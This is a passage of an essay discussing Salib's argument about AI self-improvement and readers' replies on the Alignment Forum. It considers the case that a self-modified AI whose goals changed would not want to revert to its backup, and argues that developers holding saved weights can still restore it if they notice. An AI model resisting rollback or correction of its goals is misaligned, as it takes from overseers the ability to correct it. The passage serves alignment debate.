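When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, readers objected that a system could improve itself safely, for example by using faster hardware, making copies that it deletes after a short task, or changing in small steps with backups. Salib replied that the safer routes probably bring smaller gains, and that a system whose goals had changed would not want to go back to its backup. The second reply is a good one if the system controls the backup, but developers who hold the saved weights can restore the old version whatever the new one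 prefers, provided they notice that its goals have changed.
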